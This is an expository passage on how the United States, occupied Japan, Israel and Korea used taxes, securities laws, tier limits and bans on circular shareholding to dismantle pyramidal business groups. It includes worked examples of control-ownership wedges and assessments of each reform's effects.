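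There is little direct testimony from companies about why they dismantled their pyramids. Morck relied on a 1937 study by the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, which listed 30 companies that had recently simplified their holding-company structures. Bank and Cheffins found that only seven belonged to pyramids. Six were utilities, and three of those gave the 1935 Act as a reason for the change. Using their own definition of a group, Kandel and colleagues identified two companies on the list that explicitly cited the tax, one in the Du Pont group and one in the Mellon group.

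Railways might have offered a cleaner test of the tax's effect. Kandel and colleagues say that railway groups avoided the tax by filing consolidated returns until they lost that option in 1942. The average stakes held by the Pennsylvania Railroad and the Southern Railway then rose. But Bank says that groups in general regained consolidated returns that same year, which is hard to reconcile with railways losing them. Many other railway groups had disappeared in the 1930s without any new regulation, as the Depression cut demand and trucks took traffic.

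### The Investment Company Act

The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulated listed companies whose assets were mainly shares in other companies. According to Kandel and colleagues, such a company had to disclose more, borrow less and avoid deals with the companies whose shares it held. Its executives and shareholders could not help manage those companies. A family at the top of a pyramid would therefore have become a passive investor in its own group.

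The 1940 Act exempted holding companies with stakes above 50% in their subsidiaries, along with holding companies in utilities and railways. In practice, it made controlling an industrial group through small stakes very difficult. A controller with $1 million can control $125 million of equity through 20% stakes at three successive levels, but only $8 million through 50% stakes and about $1.6 million through the 85% stakes needed to avoid the dividend tax. The tax exemption was therefore much harder for a controller to meet than the Act's 50% threshold.

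By 1950 the average stake was above 50% in every surviving group, which Kandel and colleagues take as a sign that the Act may have worked. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the averages had already been above 50% in 1940 in every group except the Pennsylvania Railroad, and the Act did not apply to railways. None of the groups appeared on the SEC's 1949 list of companies facing action under the Act. Many controllers also raised their stakes much higher than 50%, which suggests they were not doing so only to satisfy the Act.

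The Act may have mattered more as a deterrent. No entirely new group formed during the 1940s, and if someone built one from 20% or 30% stakes, the Act forbade the top company to manage the companies it held. According to Bank and Cheffins, the Act also barred an investment company from owning more than 5% of another, but pyramids of investment companies had been uncommon even before that.

### Laws with little measurable effect

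Antitrust cases rose from 66 in the 1930s to 640 in the 1940s. But only 15 of the 900 companies that left business groups between 1937 and 1950 had been antitrust defendants. Four of the 15 were public companies, and the cases against two of those four were dismissed.

Estate tax is a more plausible cause, though Kandel and colleagues leave the question open. Top rates rose to record levels by the early 1940s, and heirs may have to sell companies to pay. But the dates when groups ended do not match the dates when their controllers died. Among 20 family groups for which Kandel and colleagues give both dates, 12 ended before the controller or founder died, while the Du Pont and Rockefeller groups lasted more than a decade after theirs died. Many families had also set up trusts and foundations that reduced the tax. Owners might still have sold companies during their lifetimes to prepare for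 the tax, which a comparison of dates would not show.

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 gave banks until 1934 to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. This could have weakened groups that relied on their own banks for capital, but the Act affected banks in only four groups. Of those four, Kuhn-Loeb broke up in the 1930s, Morgan and Stone & Webster broke up in the 1940s, and Harriman survived past 1950. Morgan and Stone & Webster also owned many utilities, and the timing of their break-up fits the enforcement of the 1935 Act better than the 1934 deadline.

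The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 may have done more to end these pyramids, though the evidence is circumstantial. They required companies to disclose more and gave shareholders stronger rights, which made it riskier for a controller to shift profits from one company to another in which she owned a larger share. A family at the top of a group gains more obviously from such transfers than scattered shareholders do, and family groups did disappear faster than widely held ones. But the dividend tax could also explain this, since a family may live on dividends from its companies, while salaried managers do not.

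### How common were the pyramids, and how wide was the gap?

Bank and Cheffins base their claim that pyramids were rare on the 1932 book by Berle and Means. Among the 200 largest non-financial companies, Berle and Means found pyramid features in 10 of 106 industrial companies, 7 of 42 railways and 14 of 52 utilities. A companion study of the 97 largest industrial companies found that most owned all or nearly all of their subsidiaries. Only 21 of the 97 had no significant business of their own, and two of those deliberately held a smaller stake in a subsidiary than they could have bought.

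Kandel and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because they look at whole groups of companies, while Berle and Means recorded how each large company was controlled. The Pennsylvania Railroad had scattered shareholders and no controlling owner, so under Berle and Means's approach it was not part of a pyramid. But it controlled 237 other companies in 1932, 43 of them public, and Kandel and colleagues count all of them as a group.

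Business groups held 81% of the assets in transport and utilities in 1932, 51% in chemicals and 37% in metals, but only 7% in food and 1% in trade. Pyramids were therefore important in some industries outside the utilities and nearly absent from others. These shares include wholly owned subsidiaries, so they overstate how much of the groups' business had minority shareholders. Only about 35 of the Morgan group's 317 companies, for example, were public.

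The gap between control and ownership also appears to have been modest. Groups held an average of 72% of the common shares in their public companies over the whole period, and the figure was similar for family and other groups. In a chain of two such stakes, the gap would be only 20 percentage points. If most groups looked like this, their break-up did more to spread control among different people than to narrow the gap.

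But counting only the main class of common shares can hide a much wider gap between votes and ownership. Suppose a company has $40 million of preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and carry no votes, and $20 million of common shares. A parent with 70% of the common shares has put in $14 million, or 23% of the equity, but casts 70% of the votes. The study would record a 70% stake and no gap. It also measures stakes from the top company downwards, so it leaves out the gap within the top company, which was often run by managers who owned very little of it.

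The Van Sweringen brothers, two railway financiers from Cleveland, show how large the true gap could be. Berle and Means calculated that an investment of less than $20 million controlled eight major railways with more than $2 billion of assets. Much of the rest was presumably debt, which the wedge also excludes. The brothers were an extreme case, and nobody has measured how typical they were.

Bank and Cheffins suggest that pyramids were scarce in most of American industry because investors were willing to fund companies directly, while entrepreneurs elsewhere needed a well-known family's name and money. They cite a study of 45 countries in which access to capital explained the presence of pyramids better than regulation did. Easier access to capital may explain why few industrial pyramids formed, but it can't easily explain why existing groups lasted through the 1930s and then shrank sharply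 in the 1940s.

Kandel and colleagues attribute that timing to a combination of laws and a political climate that gave controllers little hope of repeal. Democrats held the presidency from March 1933 until January 1953, so a group could not wait for a friendlier government. But their data include no year between 1940 and 1950. In that decade the SEC enforced the 1935 Act, the Investment Company Act took effect, the dividend tax rose, estate tax reached its peak and the country fought a war. The combined explanation is plausible, but the data would also fit one in which the utilities law caused most of the decline and the rest added little.

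### What remains of the tax

The United States still taxes dividends between companies. When Bank wrote in 2013, a company's dividends from another company were 100% exempt if it held at least 80% of the shares, 80% exempt if it held at least 20%, and 70% exempt if it held less. The 2017 tax act cut the two partial exemptions to 65% and 50%, but it also lowered the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, so the burden hardly changed. A company with a 50% stake now pays 7.35% of each dividend in tax, compared with 7% before. If a dividend passes up through three companies, each with a 50% stake in the one below, the tax takes 20.5% of it in total.

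The tax on dividends between companies is now a much stronger deterrent to pyramids than it was in the late 1930s. A controller can avoid it by holding 80% of each subsidiary, but then she has to supply most of the capital herself, which defeats the purpose of a pyramid. Early versions of President George W. Bush's tax cuts would have abolished the tax, but Congress left it in place in 2003. Canada exempts dividends on any stake of 10% or more, and Morck notes that European Union rules forbid member states to tax dividends from a subsidiary to its parent.

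Britain has no such tax, yet it also lacks pyramids. Kandel and colleagues point to a 1968 British rule that anyone bidding for 30% or more of a company must bid for all of it. The rule makes a pyramid built from 30% stakes hard to hold together, because a takeover fight soon forces either the bidder or the existing controller to buy the whole company. Similar rules seem to have had little effect in countries where takeovers are rare.

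## What did the break-ups in occupied Japan and in Israel achieve?

While the SEC was still breaking up utility groups in the United States, American officials used much harsher means to dismantle the pyramids of occupied Japan. They took the shares of the controlling families and holding companies and sold most of them to employees and local residents. The families lost control for good, but within a few years banks and companies had bought large blocks of one another's shares. In 2013, Israel took the milder step of capping the number of listed companies in a chain. Tall pyramids disappeared there too, but many families kept their businesses by buying out the minority shareholders, and debt probably shrank the groups as much as the law did.

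### How Japan's families lost their companies

Japan's pyramids were called zaibatsu ("financial cliques"), and their founding families had been building them since the 1880s. Before the war the groups controlled more than a quarter of the country's capital and a much larger share of its heavy industry, according to Hamdani and colleagues. The four largest had hundreds of companies between them.

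The occupation authorities held the zaibatsu partly responsible for the war. The groups had supplied the army and run factories in Korea and northern China. American officials also believed the families' wealth had embittered military officers, many of whom came from poor villages. They wanted more competition and a wider spread of wealth, so complaints from minority shareholders played little part in the decision to break up the groups. Some historians think small investors had trusted the families to treat them fairly.

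The authorities set up a Holding Company Liquidation Commission, which took the shares that the top holding companies and their main subsidiaries owned in other companies, as well as the personal shareholdings of named family members. In one sample of former group companies, the commission received an average of 30% of each company's shares. Some companies also had to give up subsidiaries or issue new shares, which diluted the old owners further. Together with a few other government agencies, the commission received shares representing more than 40% of all corporate assets in Japan.

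More than half of the commission's sales went to the companies' employees and to people living near their factories, often at low fixed prices. It supervised these sales closely so that nobody could build up a new block of shares. By 1949–50 individuals held about 70% of the shares in Japanese companies, the highest level ever. The occupation authorities also dissolved every holding company, removed the prewar managers and barred them from office. Japan kept its ban on holding companies for fifty years, until 1997.

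The American utilities law had taken away owners' control but left them their share of the profits, whereas the zaibatsu families lost both. Confiscation is the surest way to reduce the capital a family directs, but few governments could carry it out. Hamdani and colleagues think such extreme measures were possible only because a foreign army had occupied Japan after a long war.

### Banks and companies buy into one another

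The large zaibatsu banks lost their parent companies but kept their size and were otherwise almost unchanged. The occupation authorities considered breaking them up in 1948, but by then they feared communism in Japan more than weak competition.

Individuals' share of the market began to fall once the Tokyo Stock Exchange reopened in 1949. Many people had bought at low fixed prices, so they could probably sell at a profit. Banks that were lending to companies in need of restructuring also began to buy shares in them, often in companies from their own former zaibatsu. The law limited a bank's stake in a company to 10%, and later to 5%. But financial firms tied to the bank could buy separate stakes, and other companies bought shares as well. By the mid-1950s individuals' share had fallen back to its prewar level. The new clusters of banks and companies became known as keiretsu.

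Cross-holdings like these need little money. If two companies each buy $10 million of new shares from the other, neither has spent anything on balance, but each has gained a friendly shareholder. Eight friendly shareholders with 5% each have 40% of the votes, which is usually enough to protect the managers, who may own almost no shares themselves.

A company like this has no single controller, so nobody can calculate a wedge between control and ownership. But its other shareholders, like minority shareholders in a pyramid, supply most of the capital and cannot remove the people who run the company.

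Researchers have offered two explanations for the cross-holdings. Yafeh argued in 1995 that the reforms had left managers accountable to nobody, since the large owners were gone and the new ones were too small and scattered to supervise a company. On this view, banks and other companies bought shares partly to provide the missing supervision. Morck and Nakamura argued in 2005 that managers feared hostile takeovers and wanted shareholders who would not sell to a bidder. Cross-holdings would make managers more accountable under the first explanation and less accountable under the second.

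Both explanations predict that cross-holdings would spread where the reforms had removed the large owners, so the spread isn't evidence for one over the other. Hamdani and colleagues question the takeover explanation because it isn't clear who the bidders would have been, and because American companies with scattered shareholders did not build similar defences. The American comparison is imperfect, however, because US laws kept banks from becoming large shareholders in industry.

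A shorter article, *Using regulation to dismantle pyramidal business groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020), suggests that scattered ownership may have failed because the reforms spared the banks, and that a government cannot impose it where the supporting market institutions are missing. Japanese policy also changed after the occupation ended in 1952, and the government made no effort to continue the campaign against big business.

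Households also changed how they saved. Many prewar companies had raised money by selling shares, but after the reforms households mostly put their savings in banks, which lent the money to companies. Once the zaibatsu families stopped directing Japan's capital, banks directed more of it than before.

### Why Israel decided to count tiers

Most of Israel's large groups were much younger than the zaibatsu and had done little to develop the economy. Many dated from the 1990s, when a small number of heavily indebted buyers acquired companies that the government was privatising. Group companies were no more profitable than independent ones and grew no faster. In the 2008 financial crisis, the groups' shares and bonds fell sharply, and Israelis discovered how much of their retirement savings depended on the groups. Some of the largest groups lobbied for a bailout, which the government refused.

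In October 2010 Israel's government appointed a committee of senior officials and regulators to study the country's business groups. The committee found that 88% of companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange had a controlling shareholder, according to the OECD's *Case study on Israel*. More than half of the groups had at least three tiers of listed companies, and one had seven. Israel already required listed companies to have one vote per share, and the committee saw these pyramids as a way around that rule.

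The committee also worried about Israel's control premium, the amount above the market price that a buyer pays for a controlling block. A study of 39 countries had put it at about 27% in Israel and 14% on average. A high premium suggests that control is worth a lot to whoever holds it, possibly because a controller can take benefits that other shareholders don't receive.

The committee's interim report in October 2011 focused on corporate governance and proposed measures such as special votes to give minority shareholders more power over a controller's decisions. Its final report in 2012 recommended a limit on tiers instead. The OECD gives three reasons for the change. Governance rules work poorly when the conflict between a controller and the other shareholders is severe, and they do little about risks to the whole economy. A limit on tiers is also easier to follow and enforce than a limit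 on the wedge.

The last reason is that listed companies are easy to count. To enforce a limit on the wedge instead, a regulator would have to choose a method for measuring control rights through a chain and defend its figures against every group's lawyers.

Israel also continued to reform corporate governance. Amendments in 2011 raised the share of minority shareholders needed to approve unusual deals with the controller from a third to a majority. Deals lasting more than three years needed fresh approval every three years. A specialised court for company cases also opened that year. These changes make it harder to credit the limit on tiers with any later improvement in the treatment of minority shareholders.

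### What the law required

The government's first bill would have limited only new companies' pyramids to two listed tiers, the Jerusalem Post reported in 2012. The committee had likewise proposed letting existing groups keep three. The law that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed in December 2013 applied the two-tier limit to both new and existing groups. The vote was 73 to 0, according to PYMNTS's *Israel* (2013), a news report from the time.

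Groups had to cut their pyramids to three tiers by December 2017 and two by December 2019. Existing pyramids received no permanent exemption, according to XBMA's *Israel's Anti-Concentration Law*, and a trustee could sell the holdings of a group that missed a deadline. Globes' *Knesset passes Concentration Law* reports that the Knesset's Finance Committee chose the long transition so that groups could sell large companies in an orderly way. "We have brought about the dispersal of economic power in the country," finance minister Yair Lapid said on the night of the vote.

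A company counted as a tier only if its shares or bonds traded on the Tel Aviv exchange, so two tiers meant one listed company controlling another. The American utilities law, by contrast, had allowed two holding companies above an operating company. The Israeli law ruled out the most extreme gaps between control and ownership but still allowed a substantial one. With stakes of 50% throughout, the gap is 25 percentage points with two tiers, compared with just over 49 in a chain of seven.

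The law also separated finance from other business. It covered financial groups with more than 40 billion shekels of assets (about $11.4 billion at the time) and non-financial groups with more than 6 billion shekels of annual sales or debt. By December 2019, nobody who controlled a large non-financial group could control a large financial one or hold more than 10% of it. The limit was 5% if the financial company had no controlling shareholder.

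Legislators adopted this rule because a group that owns a bank or insurer can steer loans to its own companies and may learn the business secrets of competitors who borrow there. If the group's other businesses fail, they may also endanger the bank and the public's savings.

Two other parts of the law were less specific. One required ministries to consider a group's power across the whole economy before giving it a licence, a franchise or a privatised company. The other required the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Israel to set limits on lending to business groups by December 2014.

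### What happened to the groups

The Knesset's research centre reviewed the results two months after the final deadline in *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law* (Botosh, 2020). It found that every group had complied with the limit on tiers, except in one disputed case. Several other measures fell sharply.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
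| Groups with at least three listed companies | 34 (2008) | 13 (2019) | Hamdani and colleagues |
| Listed companies in those groups | 114 (2012) | 72 (2019) | Hamdani and colleagues |
| Those groups' share of market value | Over 70% (2010) | About 30% (2019) | Hamdani and colleagues |
| Share of market value held by groups active in at least two fields | 54% (2010) | 34% (2014 and 2017) | Botosh |
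| Listed companies in a third or lower tier | 67 (2010) | 13 (September 2017) | XBMA |

The fall in the groups' share of stock market value overstates how much business left them, because pyramids inflate the original figure. Suppose company B is worth $200 million and company A's only asset is half of B. A is worth $100 million, so the exchange lists $300 million of shares for one $200 million business. If the family that controls A puts $100 million into it and A buys the rest of B, the listed value falls to $200 million. The group has lost a third of its market value, but the family still runs the same business.

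A ranking of Israel's 100 leading enterprises, which does not depend on stock prices, shows much less change. Botosh calculates that business groups earned 25% of these enterprises' income in 2016 and 23% in 2019, while their share of employees fell from 22% to 20%. The comparison misses any decline before 2016, but it covers the years of both deadlines.

The gap between control and ownership narrowed in the Israeli groups that survived because they had fewer tiers. The average size of their control blocks did not change, and a controlling shareholder still needs no larger a stake than before to control the company directly below. Surviving groups in the United States had both cut their tiers and increased their stakes in the companies that remained.

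Minority shareholders may have gained too. The OECD cites preliminary research on 13 sales of control between 2006 and 2014, in which the average premium was only 4.6%. But the sample is very small, and every sale took place at least three years before the final deadline for the tier limit. If the drop is real, the governance amendments of 2011 are at least as likely as the tier limit to have caused it.

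### How much of this did the law cause?

Nearly all of the decline in the large groups' share of market value came before the law's first deadline in December 2017, which makes it harder to give the law most of the credit. The share fell from about 70% in September 2010 to 23% in December 2015, and was 24% at the end of 2018, according to figures from Konstantin Kosenko, a Bank of Israel economist who co-wrote the four-country study. The narrower measure in the table had stopped falling by 2014.

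Groups may have acted early because they expected the law. The stock exchange's researchers say companies began to carry out the committee's recommendations in late 2011. Early action may explain some of the fall, but the limit on tiers became a recommendation only in 2012, and by then the groups had been in financial trouble for several years.

Companies' own explanations also point to debt. Israel's securities regulator examined 68 listed companies that removed a tier between 2010 and 2018. The reported reason was financial difficulties in 31 cases, business strategy in 20, and the law in only 11, or 16%. Companies cited the law more often in a separate count by the stock exchange, in which 14 of the 29 group companies that changed their structure after the law passed mentioned it among their reasons.

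These answers probably understate the law's influence. A controller in financial difficulty might once have refinanced her debts and kept the pyramid. After 2013 she had to find money while banks were cutting their loans to groups, and the law would soon force her to restructure anyway. She could truthfully report financial difficulties even if the law had made them worse.

Hamdani and colleagues count only the listed companies that the law directly affected, and find 37. Of these, 28 had to change because of the limit on tiers and nine because of the separation of finance from other business. Twenty-one of the 37 left the stock exchange or merged with another company in their group. These buyouts narrowed the gap between control and ownership but left the same families in charge.

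Most of the groups that sold companies to outsiders after 2013 were in financial distress. Creditors took over some of the ailing companies. The largest group, IDB, was close to collapse in 2013 and passed as a whole to a new controller, the Argentine businessman Eduardo Elsztain. By 2020 it was close to bankruptcy again.

The limit on tiers mostly helped minority shareholders and left the families' businesses alone when the controllers were solvent. Insolvent controllers lost companies, but the law was only one of several pressures on them. New bankruptcy rules also made it easier for creditors to take over a failed group, and without them insolvent controllers might have kept control for longer.

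### Ways around the limit

IDB kept its fourth listed tier until November 2017, shortly before the deadline. IDB Development, the listed company near the top of the group, owned 71% of Discount Investments, which controlled further listed companies. IDB Development sold this stake to a private company that Elsztain owned. The sale shortened the chain by one tier, because Discount Investments was now beside IDB Development instead of below it, but Elsztain still controlled both companies.

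IDB Development had also offered to lend the buyer money for the purchase. A Ministry of Justice official told the Knesset's Finance Committee that the plan's only apparent purpose was to evade the law. XBMA's commentary defends the sale, arguing that the law limits the number of listed tiers and does not restrict deals within a group.

That is a fair reading of the limit, and it shows how little a limit on tiers may require. The sale raised Elsztain's direct ownership of Discount Investments. But to the extent that the loan paid for it, investors in IDB Development were still financing his control, now through debt instead of shares. The gap between his control and his ownership would have narrowed even if he had put in little new money.

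The one disputed case at the final deadline also involved this group. Discount Investments controlled a property company, PBC, which controlled another, Gav-Yam. PBC reduced its stake in Gav-Yam to 34.9% and announced that it no longer controlled the company. Two campaigning organisations replied that PBC still had by far the largest stake and that Elsztain controlled Gav-Yam's board. The Ministry of Justice was reviewing the matter in early 2020.

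Israeli securities law presumes that a shareholder with half the votes has control. Below that level, regulators have to show that the shareholder can direct the company's activity. The American utilities law would have covered PBC's stake automatically, because its threshold was 10%.

Groups can also avoid the limit on tiers through foreign listings, because a company listed only in New York or London does not count as a tier. A group can place such companies at the top of its chain. The Tel Aviv exchange complained that this rule gave Israeli companies a reason to leave.

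Israel also kept a tax rule that favours pyramids. A company pays no corporate tax on dividends from another Israeli company, so profits can move up a chain without the repeated tax that American groups faced. The Bank of Israel suggested in its 2009 report that the government consider taxing these dividends, and a campaigning organisation has since proposed ending the exemption.

### Finance and credit

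The rule separating finance from other business forced controllers to give up large companies more reliably than the limit on tiers did. A family could comply with the limit on tiers by buying out minority shareholders, but nobody could keep both a large bank and a large industrial group by buying more shares.

Botosh identifies eight groups that had to choose. Three sold their financial companies and three sold or reduced their non-financial ones. The Ofer family's group split in two, with Eyal Ofer keeping a bank stake and Liora Ofer keeping the property business. The remaining group belonged to Shari Arison, who controlled Bank Hapoalim, the country's largest bank, with about 29% of all bank assets. She sold her construction company in 2018 and then gave up control of the bank.

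Some of the buyers were private equity funds, which became the new controllers. In other cases no controller replaced the old one. For example, institutional investors and the public bought the shares of the fuel company Paz. The proportion of listed companies without a controlling shareholder rose from 11% in 2010 to 20% in 2018.

The law's own limits on credit never took effect. An official committee proposed in 2014 that no group should receive more than 5% of all business credit, but the proposal never became a bill. A lender can't see how much a group has borrowed elsewhere, and the regulators had authority over lenders but not borrowers.

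The Bank of Israel had meanwhile tightened its separate rules for banks. Until 2011 a bank could lend a single group of borrowers up to 30% of the bank's capital. The limit then fell to 25%, and from 2015 the Bank of Israel applied it to core capital, a stricter measure that is about 40% smaller. A bank with $10 billion of capital could lend one group $3 billion before 2011 but about $1.5 billion after 2015. The Bank of Israel also restricted loans that financed the purchase of controlling stakes.

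The 20 largest groups of borrowers received 54.6% of banks' business lending in 2008 and 30.4% in 2017. Their debt to banks fell from 209 billion shekels to 124 billion, while total business lending by banks rose slightly. Bond investors replaced some of this money, and in 2017 companies in business groups still accounted for 55% of the value of bonds on the Tel Aviv exchange. Even so, controllers had less borrowed money to use. These limits may have done more than the limit on tiers to reduce the capital that groups direct, although nobody has separated the two effects.

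Japan's reformers had spared the banks, and Hamdani and colleagues conclude that breaking up business groups should also involve restraining financial institutions. Israel restrained its banks and insurers, and they did not become the dominant owners of former group companies. But institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, raised their share of the stock market from 15.3% in 2013 to 22.7% in 2019. The break-ups explain only part of this growth, because some of it came from compulsory pensions and new savings schemes.

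The four-country study also recommends rules designed specifically for business groups, applied consistently over many years and with broad political support. The Israeli case is encouraging in one respect, since Israel acted without a depression like the one that preceded the American reforms or a lost war like the one that preceded the Japanese ones. The study calls its conclusions tentative because it covers only four countries, which were not chosen at random.

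### The law since 2020

The most active part of the law today is the review of licences and privatisations. A committee of senior officials keeps a list of "concentrated entities" and advises ministries before they give a listed entity rights to essential infrastructure. The list contained 75 groups in September 2019. Companies are listed because of their size, market position or media influence, whether or not their controllers have more control than ownership.

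The committee has used this role to bargain. In 2017 it opposed a new electricity licence for Idan Ofer's group, which already held about 20 infrastructure rights and had a stake in a television channel. In 2019 it agreed that the group could obtain more licences and expand in electricity if it gave up some political influence by selling its media holdings and staying out of the Israeli media for 25 years.

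The food company Strauss joined the list in July 2026 after its turnover reached 7 billion shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A turnover of NIS 7B has entered Strauss into the list*. Any request it makes for a franchise, an infrastructure licence or a privatised company now requires a review. In August 2026, the Globes explainer *What Is the Concentration Committee?* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the committee had opposed the infrastructure company Shapir's attempt to take over the Ashdod oil refinery.

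## What did Korea's rules against circular shareholding change?

Korea's rules removed most of the ownership loops in its business groups, but the families that ran the groups kept control with about as little ownership as before. Between 2011 and 2018, the share of listed group companies in loops fell from 27% to 5%, while the average gap between control and ownership barely changed. Unlike Israel, which had limited the number of tiers in a pyramid, Korea encouraged groups to turn their loops into pyramids, which outsiders could at least understand.

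### How a ban on holding companies encouraged loops

Korean business groups, known as chaebol, grew from the 1960s with subsidised government loans and protection from imports. By 2010, companies in business groups made up 57% of the value of the Korean stock market, compared with an average of 14% in 29 OECD countries (Jones, 2018, *Reforming the Large Business Groups to Promote Productivity and Inclusion in Korea*).

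In 1986 the Korean government banned holding companies because it feared they would concentrate economic power. It also restricted two-way shareholding, in which two affiliates own shares in each other. A business group could get around both rules by adding a third company to form a loop, so that A owned shares in B, B in C, and C in A. *Governance Transparency and Firm Value* (Chattopadhyay, Shin and Wang, 2023) reports that groups relied more heavily on loops after the ban on holding companies. By the early 2000s about a quarter of group companies belonged to a loop.

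Loops also let a company report new capital that no outsider supplied. In an example from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a family controls a textile company that provides $3 million of a new chemical company's $10 million of capital. The chemical company helps fund a shipping company, which helps fund an energy company, which then puts $1 million into the chemical company. The chemical company's capital rises to $11 million, and the share the family directs rises from 30% to 36%. If 30% is enough for control, the textile company can now sell $700,000 of its chemical shares and use the money elsewhere.

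The Asian financial crisis of 1997 turned public opinion against the groups. Several collapsed under their debts, and Korea had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. Regulators worried that loops had spread financial trouble from one company to the next. However, several studies found that group companies came through the crisis better than independent ones because they could get capital from their affiliates.

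Korea allowed holding companies again in 1999 to make ownership clearer and restructuring easier, according to the OECD's *Case study on Korea*. A holding company had to own at least 30% of each listed subsidiary and 50% of each unlisted one, and could not borrow more than its own equity. Few groups had a reason to convert, since their circular shareholdings already gave them control. In 2007 the government therefore lowered the minimum stakes to 20% and 40% and let holding companies borrow up to twice their equity.

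The lower minimum made pyramids much cheaper to build. With stakes of 30%, $1 million buys control of $3.3 million of equity in a listed subsidiary and $11 million in that subsidiary's own listed subsidiary. With stakes of 20%, the figures are $5 million and $25 million. The rules still limited the height of these pyramids, because the lower subsidiary had to own all of any company below it.

Korea also encouraged pyramids by cutting the tax on dividends between companies, a tax the United States had used to discourage them. A holding company paid no tax on a subsidiary's dividends if it owned 40% of a listed subsidiary or 80% of an unlisted one. Otherwise, it paid tax on only 20% of the dividends.

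In 2014 Korea amended the Fair Trade Act, its competition law, to ban the largest groups from forming new loops or adding to the stakes in existing ones. If a merger created a loop, the group had to sell the shares within a set period. But the law exempted loops that already existed, and ten groups still had 282 of them in May 2017.

Moon Jae-in became president that month after promising to make reform of the chaebol a top priority. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, which regulates the groups, pressed them to remove their remaining loops, and by July 2019 only 11 were left, in two groups. No law had required the groups to do this, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the removals to the threat of stricter regulation.

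Korea's other restrictions were less consistent. Hamdani and colleagues write that governments added exemptions to the limits on shareholding between affiliates. They seem to be mistaken, however, in saying that Korea abolished its limits on voting by groups' financial companies in 2009. The OECD describes those limits as in force in 2019, and the current Act still has an article on them, according to a translation from KLRI, a Korean institute for legislation research.

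### Following profits and votes around a loop

The weakest-link convention, which takes the smallest voting stake in a chain as a person's control rights, does not work when shareholdings form a loop. A chain can go round the loop any number of times, so infinitely many chains connect the family to each company. Almeida, Park and colleagues developed another method for Korean groups in *The Structure and Formation of Business Groups* (2011), and Chattopadhyay and colleagues adopt it.

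The formula for cash-flow rights is

u = f′(I − C)⁻¹

The list f contains the family's direct stake in each company, and f′ is that list written as a row. C is a table of the companies' stakes in one another, with company i's share of company j in row i and column j. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The result, u, lists the family's cash-flow rights in each company.

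To see why this works, suppose a company pays out a dollar. The family and the affiliates that own stock directly each receive their portion. The affiliates then pay out what they received, some to the family and some to other affiliates, and so on. The inverse (I − C)⁻¹ is the sum of all these rounds, I + C + C² + C³ + ⋯.

Suppose a family owns 30% of A, A owns 30% of B, B owns 30% of C, and C owns 20% of A. When A pays out a dollar, the family receives 30 cents and C receives 20 cents. When C pays out its 20 cents, B receives 6 cents, and when B pays out those 6 cents, A receives 1.8 cents. A pays that out too, and the cycle repeats. The family receives a total of 30 ÷ (1 − 0.018), or about 30.5 cents, so its cash-flow rights in A are 30.5%. Its rights in B are 30% of that, or 9.2%, and its rights in C are 30% of its rights in B, or 2.7%.

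For control rights, the method assumes that a family that controls a company also directs that company's votes in its affiliates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the threshold for control at 30%, as Korean law does. The family's control rights in a company are its own stake plus the stakes of other companies it controls, and it controls the company if that total is at least 30%. Here the family directs 50% of the votes in A (30% directly and 20% through C) and 30% in both B and C.

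| Company | Control rights with the loop | Cash-flow rights with the loop | Wedge with the loop (points) | Wedge without the loop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30.5% | 19.5 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 9.2% | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| C | 30% | 2.7% | 27.3 | 27.3 |

If C sells its stake in A to the public, the loop and the wedge in A disappear. But the family still controls all three companies, and the wedges in B and C remain. The wedge in B grows slightly, because the family no longer receives the small amount of profit that reached it through the loop.

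The amount going round could be even smaller in real groups. Lotte, a retail and food group with more than 70 companies, had a loop in 2016 in which Lotte Confectionery owned 7.9% of Lotte Shopping. Lotte Shopping owned 34% of Daehong Communications, which owned 3.3% of Lotte Confectionery. Less than a tenth of a cent of each dollar that Lotte Confectionery paid out came back through this loop. The family benefited from the loop mainly because it gave them an extra 3.3% of Lotte Confectionery's votes.

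The effect of removing a loop depends on who buys the shares. If the family in the example buys C's 20% stake in A, the family's stake in A rises to 50%. The wedges between control and ownership then fall to zero in A, 15 points in B and 25.5 points in C, but the family has to pay for the shares.

Loops matter most when the family's own stake is too small to control the group. Suppose the family owns 15% of A. With C's 20%, it directs 35% of A's votes, which is above the 30% threshold. But it directs C only because it controls A, so its control of each company depends on the other. If C sells its stake to the public, the family is left with 15% of A and no longer meets the threshold for any of the three companies. To get back to 30%, it must buy another 15% of A. A ban on loops can therefore force some families to give up control or spend a lot of money, while others lose almost nothing.

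Wedges measured by the Korean method are not always comparable with those measured by the weakest-link method. In a pyramid with 50% stakes throughout, both methods give the controlling family 50% of the votes in the bottom company. But if a family owns 30% of A and A owns 90% of B, the weakest-link method gives the family 30% of the votes in B, while the Korean method gives it 90%.

### How the groups unwound their loops

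The simplest way to break a loop was for one company to sell its shares in another. Selling them to outsiders could weaken the family's control, but it could be expensive for the family to buy them itself. Lotte's controlling Shin family spent about $1 billion on such purchases while the group moved to a holding company.

Groups could save the family money by splitting and merging companies instead. Each company in the loop split into a holding company and an operating company, and its shareholders received shares in both. The holding companies then merged into one, where the family concentrated its ownership. Lotte used this method as well.

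Families could increase their control further by exchanging shares. Suppose a family owns 20% of a company worth $100 million, which splits into a holding company worth $30 million and an operating company worth $70 million. The family now owns 20% of each. It gives the holding company its $14 million of operating-company shares in return for new holding-company shares of equal value. The holding company is then worth $44 million, and the family owns $20 million of it, or about 45%.

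The family has more than doubled its share of the holding company, to 45.5%, without spending any cash. It still controls 20% of the operating company's votes, through the holding company, but its share of the operating company's profits has fallen from 20% to 9.1% (45.5% of 20%). The exchange has created a gap of 10.9 percentage points between the family's votes and its share of profits, which were equal before.

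Treasury shares, which a company has bought back and still holds, could also strengthen the family's position. They carry no votes, but when a company holding 10% of its own shares split in two, the holding company kept those shares and received 10% of the new operating company. The new shares did carry votes, so the family gained a voting block paid for with the original company's money. The government banned this practice for listed companies at the end of 2024.

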